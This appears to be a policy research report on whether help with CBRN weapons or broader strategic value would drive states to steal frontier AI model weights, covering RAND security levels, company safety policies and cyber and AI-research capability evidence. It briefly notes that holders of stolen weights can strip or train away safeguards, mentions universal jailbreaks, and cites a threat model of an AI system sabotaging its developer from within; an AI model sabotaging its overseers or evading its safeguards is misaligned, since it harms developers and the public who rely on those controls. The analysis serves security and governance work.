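# Whether weapons uplift or general strategic value drives nation-state theft of frontier model weights

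## The claim that states would steal a model for its help with weapons

A frontier AI model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable AI systems of its day. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models at great expense and sell access to them over the internet, but keep the models on servers they control. Some AI safety policies call for protection against theft by governments once a model could substantially help a state program for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. That rule is easily read as a claim that a government would steal the model for its help with such weapons. But a government might want the same model for its economy, cyber operations, conventional forces or AI research, and in that case it might try to steal the model well before it could help with CBRN weapons.

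### What a thief would take

The target of such a theft is the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes of storage. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the US research organisation RAND (2024) singled them out among a developer's assets because they hold the end result of all the data, computing power and research that went into training. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights avoids that expense and needs only the model's architecture (the layout of its network), which it may be possible to work out from the weights, and computing power to run the model. RAND put the cost of running it at less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At that price, a few dozen analysts could use the model for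 very little money, but running it for a whole country's industry would be a serious expense.

A paying customer can already query the same model, so a thief gains only the abilities that the customer lacks. The developer can log or refuse a customer's questions or close the account, whereas a thief can run the model in private. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, notes that many limits on a model's behaviour are in its weights, so an adversary who has the weights could remove those limits and redistribute the altered model at scale. The thief can also retrain the model on material that no government would send to a foreign company, such as intelligence files or test data. And a stolen copy keeps working if relations with the producing state worsen. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out that for a country without a frontier developer, access to these models is a privilege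 that the producing state grants, and so can presumably withdraw.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), describes stolen weights as a capability the thief can use at once, with no further research. A stolen training method, by contrast, only helps build later models, and only if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to apply it. For a state that has those, a good method may be worth more than any single model, because it can be used again for each new generation. Methods are also harder to guard, since some are simple enough to leak in a conversation, while weights take up terabytes. Stolen weights can also reveal some of the methods that produced them.

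Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which copies some of the second model's abilities without taking its weights. Townsend (2026) reported in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* that US security agencies accuse China-based AI companies of doing this to American models. Distillation works only on a model that the copier can query, and it copies only what appears in the model's answers.

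### Security levels

RAND sorted attackers into five categories by the people, time and money behind an operation, and defined five matching security levels (SLs). The figures for each category are rough upper bounds for a single operation.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
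| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and company insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million (insiders have less money but more access) |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, one year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion |

State-level security here means RAND's SL4 and SL5. Companies use their own scales, and their numbers don't match RAND's. For example, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a commentary on company safety plans, likens level 4 of Anthropic's scale to RAND's SL5.

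The gap between SL4 and SL5 matters for any argument about motive. According to RAND, the top cyber nations can each mount more than 100 standard (SL4) operations a year, but only a handful of top-priority (SL5) ones. These states have already paid for their tools, staff and access, so one more operation costs them far less than it would a newcomer. A fairly mild interest in a model might therefore prompt a standard operation. A top-priority operation would have to be worth more than almost anything else the intelligence services could do with the same people.

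Developers are some way from either level. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, that parts of it might take years to build, and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies. On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, and Reuters could not verify the report (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Still, Anthropic's own risk report from August had placed state attackers who chain together previously unknown software flaws outside the scope of its safeguards. Closing the gap would mean cutting systems off from outside networks and restricting what staff can access, which could slow the development of new models (Mehta,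 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Because these measures are so burdensome, a developer needs some rule for when to adopt them.

### Where help with weapons ends

Weapons uplift means the added ability a model gives someone to develop CBRN weapons, compared with working without it. General strategic value means a model's worth to a state for everything else: its economy, cyber operations, intelligence, conventional military uses and AI research. Drones, missiles, targeting software and cyber weapons all count as general strategic value here because the rule under test concerns CBRN weapons. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, also treats cyberattacks separately from biological and chemical risks.

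The border is still a stipulation, and it could be drawn elsewhere. Missiles are the hardest case, because a state that has a nuclear warhead and no way to deliver it has an incomplete deterrent, so a missile engineer may well be working on the nuclear program in effect. Here, help with a warhead or a chemical or biological agent, or with fitting either to a missile or drone, counts as weapons uplift, while help with engines, airframes and guidance does not. Cyber weapons are hard to classify for a different reason, which is that an attack on a power grid or a chemical plant could kill many people without any CBRN weapon. A model's skills also don't divide along this border, since the one that speeds up engineering calculations for a turbine may speed them up for a warhead too.

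The answer depends on what counts as a weapon. If drones, targeting and cyber weapons count, the claim that states want AI for weapons is close to a truism about armed forces. It would also no longer support a threshold based only on CBRN ability, since a model may be valuable to an army long before it is useful to a weapons chemist.

### Two accounts of the motive

A benefit is a driving motive if the state would not attempt the theft without it, even with all the other benefits in place. If a government would like help with nerve agents but would have stolen the model anyway for its skill at finding software flaws, the weapons help is not a driving motive. If the weapons help and the economic value would each be enough alone to motivate the theft, neither counts as driving under this definition, because removing either one changes nothing. This is less of a problem than it looks for setting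 a security threshold, which depends on which of the two first becomes large enough to motivate the theft.

The inference behind the common reading of the policies, which one can call the weapons account, runs as follows.

1. A model past a certain level of ability would substantially help state weapons programs.
2. States would want to steal the model for that reason.
3. The states able to steal it are among those that would gain this help.
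4. So that level of ability marks the point at which a developer needs state-level security.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow from the first three premises, even if they are all true, because it also assumes that no other motive would lead states to steal a model sooner. If a state would already steal a model that is useless for weapons, the weapons level doesn't mark when theft would begin.

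The second premise has some support. A ministry that wants software written can buy a subscription, but a weapons laboratory would run into refusals and reveal its questions to a foreign company. Bengio and colleagues record that several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices making biological weapons. A weapons program has more reason to want the weights the better such safeguards work. Cyber operators face a similar obstacle, though, so this reason for theft is not specific to CBRN weapons. The third premise looks weaker. The few states that can mount an SL5 operation may be the ones whose weapons scientists least need a model's help, and a state that would gain a great deal may lack the hackers to carry out the theft.

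The rival account has the same form.

1. A model past a certain level of ability would be of great value to a state's economy, cyber operations, intelligence, conventional forces or AI research, whether or not it helps with CBRN weapons.
2. States would want to steal the model for that value.
3. The states able to steal it are among those that could put it to use.
4. So a developer needs state-level security once this general value is large enough, which may happen before the model is any help with CBRN weapons.

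In support, *AI Security Priorities* warns that a key adversary with stolen weights could wipe out what may be years of technological advantage. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* argues that the main danger lies in models that developers use internally and have not yet released, because these could strengthen China's military. Both are forecasts by people arguing for better security, not evidence of what any government has decided.

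The rival account has weak points too. Selling access to a stolen model would probably be unprofitable. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, which is presented as a quick list of reasons for theft, argues that a state such as Russia lacks the chips and the economies of scale to undercut OpenAI. Banerjee allows a possible exception for an unreleased model that beats everything on the market for its price. Otherwise the economic value would have to come from using the model, and the thief has cheaper substitutes for that in paid access, distillation and open-weight models, which anyone can download. None of these substitutes gives a state an unreleased model, so the account relies more on the argument about internal models than on the one about economic gain in general. Every frontier model also has some general value, so without a threshold for how much is enough, the account implies that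 all of them need state-level security at once.

### Likely theft and disastrous theft

The claim that a model's help with weapons makes theft more likely is separate from the claim that it makes theft more harmful, and a policy may rest on either. The expected harm from theft in a year is the chance that a state steals the model multiplied by the harm if it does. On the weapons account, passing the weapons threshold raises the chance of theft. Someone who rejects that claim can still defend the same threshold because passing it raises the harm a theft would cause.

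Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of theft *p* stays at 5% because states want the model for other reasons, while the harm from a theft *h* rises from 1 to 50 when the model becomes able to help with CBRN weapons. Expected harm then rises from 0.05 to 2.5, so a large increase in security makes sense at that point even though no state would steal the model for its weapons help. The state that steals the weights also doesn't have to be the one that misuses them. It could pass them on or lose them, and they might then be misused by a group that could never have broken into the developer.

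So evidence against the motive claim does not by itself refute a CBRN threshold, but it does affect when developers need to prepare. If general value attracts states, *p* may already be high while *h* is still low, and a developer that waits to prepare until its models are close to helping with weapons will start late. RAND notes that most advanced hacking groups persist for years before anyone discovers them. An intruder who broke in to steal an ordinary coding model could still be in the network when that model's successor crosses the threshold.

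### Evidence of motive without a confirmed theft

Nobody has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights. Bengio and colleagues reported no confirmed and publicly documented weight theft of any kind as of December 2025, and no such case had come to light by early December 2026. Weights have leaked in other ways. RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which the weights of a leading model of its time leaked and could not be recovered, and cites news reports about models from Meta and Mistral. The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that no state has tried, as national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they know about never become public.

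Evidence of motive therefore has to be indirect. A government's orders to its spies would be the most telling evidence, but they rarely surface. Without them, the useful evidence is whatever the two accounts predict differently. The weapons account would gain support if states pursued specialised biology models and ignored better general ones, and the rival account would gain support if they pursued coding models with no weapons knowledge. Other relevant evidence includes what states stole in earlier decades, what they have sought from AI companies, what they do with the models they can already use, and which states have a weapons program that a model could help. Criminal cases will be of limited help. In August 2026 a US judge upheld a former Google engineer's conviction for stealing trade secrets but acquitted him of espionage, finding too little proof that he had knowingly colluded with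 the Chinese government, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Other cases concern different conduct. The engineer whose arrest the US Department of Justice announced in *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) is accused of recording executives' conversations and faces trial on 20 January, according to Constantin's *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (2026).

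## How company safety policies link weapons help to theft by states

The clearest example of a rule that ties state-level security to weapons help is in the Responsible Scaling Policy of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The policy, first published in September 2023 and revised eight times since, lists abilities that would make a model dangerous and the protection each one calls for. It shows what worried Anthropic when it chose the thresholds, though not what governments want. Anthropic worried mostly about how much harm a thief could do, and it tied theft by states more closely to AI research than to weapons.

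### The thresholds of 2025

Anthropic groups its protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Each level has a deployment standard, which guards against misuse by people with access to the model, and a security standard, which guards against theft of the weights. Version 2.1 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, from March 2025, added a threshold for help to states' weapons programs. The table gives the thresholds in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect that May.

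| Threshold | What the model can do | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain CBRN weapons and use them | ASL-3, against misuse and against theft by non-state attackers |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially help moderately resourced state programs that have expert teams | ASL-4 expected, with details to follow |
| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security, plus a case that the model won't pursue harmful goals of its own |
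| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically speed up AI progress | At least ASL-4 security, against theft by state-level attackers, and possibly more |

The working definition of CBRN-4 covered only biological weapons, although the name also refers to chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. A model would cross the threshold if it let a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists come close to matching a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. A state with a mature bioweapons program already had such a team. The capability tests discussed later bear on how much a model adds to these programs.

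Only the AI R&D-5 row mentions theft by states. CBRN-4 pointed to the same ASL-4 standard, so it would also have led to protection against state thieves, but Anthropic only "expected" ASL-4 for weapons, whereas it required at least ASL-4 security for AI research. Anyone who reads the CBRN-4 row as a forecast of what attracts thieves would have to read the AI R&D-5 row the same way. The policy would then support both accounts of the motive, and the firmer requirement would support general strategic value.

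Anthropic estimated that from 2018 to 2024 the computing power used to train frontier models grew about 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms contributed a further factor of 2.8, and improvements made after training contributed a factor of 3 (an informal guess). Multiplied together, these give a gain of about 35-fold a year in what the company calls effective compute, or roughly 1,000-fold over two years. Anthropic would have treated the research threshold as crossed if it saw or projected that two-year gain in a single year. The calculation doesn't involve weapons, but a state that stole a model that crossed the threshold would gain a faster way to build better models.

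### From the harm back to the thief

Anthropic also listed the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop, including criminal gangs, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and state programs that attack many targets at once. The company left out state programs that specifically target Anthropic, and about ten non-state groups with comparable resources. It reasoned that further testing should confirm that the model "would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm".

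This claim is about harm. A rule about motive would have required Anthropic to argue that such states would have no interest in the model, and it didn't argue that.

The changelog for version 2.2 contains the fullest statement of this reasoning. Anthropic removed two groups from the scope of ASL-3: employees who have, or can request, access to the systems that handle the weights, and any insider compromised by a state. It justified the change separately for each threshold. For CBRN-3, the danger is that large numbers of people get hold of an unguarded model. Anthropic thought a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets past a model's safeguards, was more likely than theft to cause this, so the few employees able to steal the weights made little difference to the risk. For AI R&D-4, the danger is that an AI system sabotages the company from within, which generally doesn't depend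 on theft.

The changelog's CBRN-3 argument doesn't cover a thief who publishes the weights or loses control of them. But this objection is about what happens after a theft, and like Anthropic's argument, it doesn't address the thief's motives.

Anthropic never wrote out the same argument for CBRN-4, but it's fairly easy to reconstruct. The dangerous user in that case is a state program, a single organisation that needs only one copy of the model. Stealing the model would serve it at least as well as a jailbreak, so the relevant thief is a state. This supports state-level security without claiming that weapons help is what would attract the state. It does assume that theft by a state is likely enough to worry about, which Anthropic did not argue.

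Anthropic's treatment of cyber operations supports the same conclusion. In 2025 it listed them as a capability that needed investigation but set no threshold, partly because the same skills might help defenders. For CBRN-3 it saw "no clear reason to expect an offsetting improvement in defensive capabilities". Benefits to defenders are important when estimating net harm to the world, but much less so to a state hacking unit, which would probably want a tool that finds software flaws even if its targets had one too.

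Anthropic also allowed for the theft of models below a threshold. When it judged whether a model was safely below one, it left a margin in case someone stole the model in the months after testing and made it more dangerous through further development.

### How the weapons threshold changed in 2026

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. The weapons thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) no longer mention state programs and cover only chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new kinds of weapon again in May. The latest version as of mid-November, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July.

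| Version | Whom the model would help | Scale of harm | Security against theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 (May 2025) | Moderately resourced state programs with expert teams | Not stated | ASL-4, expected of Anthropic itself |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | "Threat actors", for example moderately resourced teams with expert backing | Far beyond COVID-19 | Roughly RAND's SL4, recommended to the industry |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | A well-resourced team that lacks a world-leading specialist | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Roughly RAND's SL4, recommended to the industry |

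The test in version 3.4 is whether a model can replace scarce expertise. A model crosses the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to take a new weapon from design to use without recruiting one of the few specialists (perhaps hundreds worldwide) the team would otherwise have needed. Anthropic's example of such a team is a program with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading universities. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

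A small state program fits that description, and a rich terrorist group might too, but a major power fits it poorly because it may already employ the specialists. Anthropic's only stated reason for the May revision was that the new wording better tracks "the threat model of concern", so it's unclear whether the company had come to doubt that states would be the main beneficiaries.

Reaching the weapons threshold also no longer commits Anthropic to security against state attackers. Since version 3.0, the policy has separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it can't commit to following unilaterally. Those recommendations include SL4 for new chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider set of uses, and to help policymakers detect and respond to the most worrying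 threats. In 2025, it excluded states that specifically target it from the scope of ASL-3.

Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused to build defences while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. A footnote in version 2.2 already contained a milder form of this idea. It allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. The argument has some force for theft, since a state that can't break into one company may get a similar model from another. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI governance research group GovAI, concluded that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep. GovAI was also concerned that other developers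 would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

The recommendations are still based on harm. Under version 3.4, a developer should be able to argue that threat actors will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, either by using the model or by stealing its weights. That argument depends on how likely a theft is and how much damage it would do, but not on why the weights are stolen.

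### Automated research and the balance of power

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy discusses state attackers most in a separate row on automated research. The row covers systems that can fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or disrupt the global balance of power. Anthropic gives energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself as examples. For now it tests only for AI research, partly because progress there is easier to assess and partly because faster AI research could bring on all the other dangers very quickly.

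Here a developer should be able to show that the model would not help users cause a catastrophe, even users backed by "top-tier states", a phrase that doesn't appear in the weapons rows. The recommended security is again roughly SL4, but here Anthropic's plans also target the strongest attackers. They include research projects meant to reach "unprecedented levels of security" against the best-resourced attackers. In an April update to its policy page, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had launched these projects.

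This row is the closest Anthropic comes to a threshold for general strategic value. It isn't a pure case, because "weapons development" could mean nuclear warheads as well as drones, and the concern is still catastrophe. Anthropic adds that actors bound by a credible safety regime across the industry would not need to count as threats to each other's weights. A company or state bound by such a regime could still want a rival's model for commercial reasons, so the exemption makes sense only if ordinary economic theft is not the main worry.

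Anthropic stated in a securities filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met the research threshold, as Zinner reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet the threshold, though it was uncertain.

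The threshold can be met in two ways, and the relevant one is a doubling of the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due largely to automation. If ordinary progress multiplied effective compute by 9 in a year, a doubled pace would multiply it by about 81. METR, an evaluation group with access to a private version of Anthropic's risk report, found it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, though, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

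Under Anthropic's table, the case for security against top-tier states no longer depends on a finding about weapons, though the company was still working out what the determination implied. Its firmest remaining promise also depends on the research automation threshold. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a model that crosses that threshold, it will delay development and deployment as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. No weapons threshold carries a similar promise. Whether research automation is a good trigger for state-level security is a separate question, which this report returns to after presenting the evidence about thieves.

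Version 3.4 has no row for cyber operations. This would be a strange omission from a list of the abilities that attract state thieves, because hacking units are among the most obvious users of a stolen model. It is less strange in a policy about catastrophe, which Anthropic takes to mean harms such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". But a cyberattack could conceivably do that much damage, and the policy doesn't explain why Anthropic removed the 2025 entry.

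### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

In the 2025 editions of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind also recommended stronger security for models that can automate AI research (about RAND's SL4) than for models that give serious help with CBRN weapons (about SL2). It justified strong security for research models by arguing that a thief could use them to build still more powerful models, with lasting consequences for the world order.

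DeepMind's reasoning about weapons in the February 2025 edition resembles that in Anthropic's changelog. DeepMind argued that a leak could do great damage, but that the poorly resourced people who would gain most from the model were unlikely to be able to steal it. Because it judged the risk of theft by who would gain most, it asked for less security at the weapons threshold. If the threshold had been written around state programs, the same reasoning could have led it to ask for more.

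DeepMind came closest of the three companies to naming a motive for state theft when it discussed cyber operations. It raised the possibility that states would be interested in models with strong cyber skills. Those skills fall under general strategic value.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* applied the same "High" security standard to three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. In biology and chemistry, a model reached the High level if it could help novices make known agents, and OpenAI's concern was more frequent attacks by non-state groups. A higher "Critical" level covered, among other things, helping experts create highly dangerous new agents. If a model reached that level during development, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards and security. The framework had no threshold for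 help to state weapons programs. Its shared standard for the three abilities also gave no indication of which one OpenAI thought a thief would want most.

### What the authors assumed about states

None of these policies includes the second premise of the weapons account, that states would want to steal a model because it helps with weapons. The closest passage in Anthropic's documents concerns misuse by people with access. It appears in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, an archive of the company's former safety goals. In February 2026 Anthropic aimed to become better at finding holes in its chemical and biological safeguards than the combined participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses. It hoped this could keep it ahead of "state-sponsored threat actors with large teams devoted to bypassing our safeguards", and it reported success in October.

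That passage treats state interest in getting past safeguards as a realistic possibility, and the goal was specifically about chemical and biological weapons. One could argue for the second premise from this, since better safeguards make theft more attractive. Anthropic didn't make that argument, and the sentence about states reads more like a description of the most capable opponent than a forecast of what states would ask for.

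Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, raises a different worry, that authoritarian states might build AI first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he gives this as one reason not to pause AI development, and he wants the United States to keep its export controls while it seeks agreement with China on safety. He describes biological weapons and cyberattacks as misuse that a developer's safeguards can help prevent. The essay is not about theft, and Amodei runs a company that benefits from the case against pausing. But if the worry is that an authoritarian state might build AI first, stolen weights would be dangerous because they would help it catch up, whether or not it used them to develop weapons.

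In its 2025 policy, Anthropic committed itself only to the claim that a state could steal a model's weights and that the theft would be much more harmful once the model passed the CBRN-4 threshold. It was still natural to infer that states would steal weights to get help with weapons, since Anthropic named state programs as the beneficiaries at that threshold and called for a level of protection meant to stop states.

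Even an explicit statement by developers that states want models for their weapons programs would have been fairly weak evidence, because developers don't see the orders that foreign governments give their spies. They also choose thresholds partly for reasons unrelated to theft, such as whether staff can test for an ability (one reason Anthropic looks at AI research and not at energy or robotics) and whether the company can afford the protection. The missing cyber threshold is therefore no evidence that states have little interest in cyber-capable models. Developers may know more than they publish, because they can see some of the attempts to break into their systems. But their published thresholds describe what a model could do if misused, and Anthropic could have written every one of them without knowing what any particular government was trying to steal.

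## What stolen weights would be worth to different states

Another way to infer a government's motive is to estimate what it would gain from a stolen model beyond what it could get without stealing. For a rival with its own AI industry and nuclear arsenal, almost all of that gain lies outside CBRN weapons, but for a state like North Korea it is much less clear where the gain lies.

### When theft pays

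Take one use of a model, such as breaking into foreign networks. Let *S* be what the state could achieve per year with the stolen weights, *A* what it could achieve per year with its best alternative, and *T* the number of years the difference lasts. The gain from that use is

*G* = (*S* − *A*) × *T*

and theft pays if

*p* × (the sum of *G* over all uses) > *C* + *D*

where *p* is the chance that the operation succeeds, *C* is its cost, and *D* is the expected cost of discovery. A driving motive is then a use whose removal makes theft no longer worth it.

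Instead of stealing weights, a state could use its own model or an open-weight one, pay for access to a frontier model under a false name, or distill one. The best alternative depends on what the state wants to use the model for.

A state caught stealing weights could face sanctions and embarrassment, and could also lose the chance to steal better ones later. Banerjee suggests that a thief may get only one try, because developers would tighten their security afterwards. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, China's leaders expect to be able to steal the leading American company's weights perhaps once, and have to decide whether to take the current model or wait for a better one. Governments can also deliberately make discovery more damaging to the thief. In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing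 or sabotaging AI assets as the most important item on their list.

### How long a lead lasts

The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had been seven months behind American ones on average since 2023, a figure that Mahmood cited in written testimony to a US House committee. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the gap could reach nine months as the United States tightened its controls on chips and distillation. Since the best open-weight models are Chinese, a state with no AI industry can download something close to China's best. North Korea's alternative to stealing weights is therefore not much worse than China's, apart from whatever Chinese developers don't release.

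In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, whose team at RAND wrote the report on securing weights, was asked whether a stolen model would soon be out of date. He said the theft might still give an attacker years of advantage. That now looks too long for a model already on sale. An unreleased model would give a state a longer lead, roughly ten to twelve months if it were stolen three months before release.

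Nevo added that if someone can use a model to do something terrible, it hardly matters that a better one comes out a few months later. *T* is therefore the lifetime of the benefit, which may be much longer than the lifetime of the model. A weapon design still works after the model that helped with it is obsolete, and hackers keep any database they have copied. But a translation service loses its advantage once a free model matches it. Nevo was explaining that misuse worried him most, and he didn't claim that it was what would attract a state.

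### Which uses need many chips

Even a poor and heavily sanctioned state could probably manage to run a stolen frontier model. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the size of the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3, takes up 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter. Holding one copy would take about 35 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. If 500 hackers or scientists each used ten million tokens a day, it would cost about $9 million a year at RAND's 2024 figure of half a cent per thousand tokens.

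Serving a whole economy, or running AI research on a large scale, takes far more computing power. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is probably one of China's largest AI data centres. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images and chip sales to estimate that it has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. They expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's capital cost at $6.4 billion. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei's total chip production to provide roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia's.

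China also rents chips abroad, equivalent to about a million H100s in 2026, or twelve times Horinger's capacity, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). But an intelligence service would be reckless to run stolen American weights on a foreign company's machines. Rented chips mostly help China train and run its own models, which reduces what it would gain by stealing.

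A state with few chips could use stolen weights for hacking, intelligence analysis and weapons design, but they would do little for its economy or AI research. A state with many chips could use the weights for all of these purposes.

The commercial gain looks small even for China. According to the America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, distillation keeps Chinese models only a few months behind. The institute infers this from how steady the lag has been, though a steady shortage of chips might produce the same pattern. If the institute is right, Chinese companies already get much of a model's commercial value without its weights. A state that offered the stolen model to the public would also risk exposure. Banerjee notes that a developer could train a secret passphrase into its model and then try it on a rival model it suspects is a copy.

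### Cyber operations

The value of a model to hackers is easier to measure. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs, with a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. At Astra's median cost, ten thousand attempts would cost about $1.7 million.

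The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, since nobody was actively defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the results don't reflect performance in public use. But the results are a fairly good guide to what a thief would have, because someone who holds the weights can train the safeguards away.

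A state's motive to steal weights depends on how much better the stolen model is than the alternatives. In July 2026, British and American government testers tried Kimi K3 on a simulated network that takes 32 steps to break. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished six or seven times in ten. On 41 harder tasks involving flaws in a web browser component, Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe kind of break-in, while the best closed models achieved it on about 20 tasks on average.

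Many targets don't require that much skill. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributes the falling cost of attacks largely to widely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegal resellers of paid access, and none of the weaknesses it has seen attackers exploit are new. A state that wants to break into badly defended networks therefore has little reason to steal a model. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra could find and exploit serious flaws in a range of systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The gain from theft comes from targets that open models can't break into but the best closed models can.

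Paid access may be becoming less useful for reaching those targets. GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of attempts to bypass its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. A patient intelligence service could still work with the requests that get through, but the developer could monitor what it was doing.

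Defenders limit how long the advantage lasts. The head of the NCSC said in November that AI was helping companies find and fix flaws faster than ever, and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in the previous month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). If defenders have the same model as the thief, many of the flaws it finds will soon be fixed. A hacking unit should therefore most want an unreleased model, which defenders don't have. Such a model might also help with the next theft, since an AI developer whose security is around SL3 could well be one of the targets in between.

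### Faster AI research

The best-known arguments about theft by China concern AI research. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the worst case would be the theft of a model able to do AI research by itself, just before such models set off very rapid progress. China could then start the same process, which would erase any American lead. In *AI 2027*, China steals a model that has tripled its developer's pace of algorithmic progress. Banerjee imagines an internal model that makes research five times as fast and would let a lagging country leap ahead. Help with CBRN weapons is not the reason for the theft in any of these arguments, though Aschenbrenner expects the AI produced by such a race to be able to invent new weapons.

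No model came close to this in 2024, but researchers have now measured part of it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave eight open-ended AI research problems to 20 models and 24 human experts. The models and experts only designed experiments and drew conclusions, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with that computing time as the best human attempt on each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

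If a state's own models follow the same trend seven months behind, the stolen model would be about five times as efficient as the state's own on the day of the theft, since 2^(7/3) ≈ 5. Three months later the ratio would be 2.5, and after seven months the state's own models would have caught up. The ratio would average about 2.5 over those seven months. For a state that can't buy more chips, getting 2.5 times as much out of the ones it has would be very valuable.

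Other results in *TasteVal* point to a smaller gain. The quality of the models' final results, regardless of computing time, doubled only every 14.6 months, so a seven-month lead improves quality by a factor of about 1.4. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, which is closer to real research, efficiency fell by roughly half. They also found no new idea in the 540 model submissions they classified. The experts didn't produce one either, but the result is still some evidence against the explosive progress that Aschenbrenner had in mind. The problems also ran on one chip, whereas frontier research uses many thousands.

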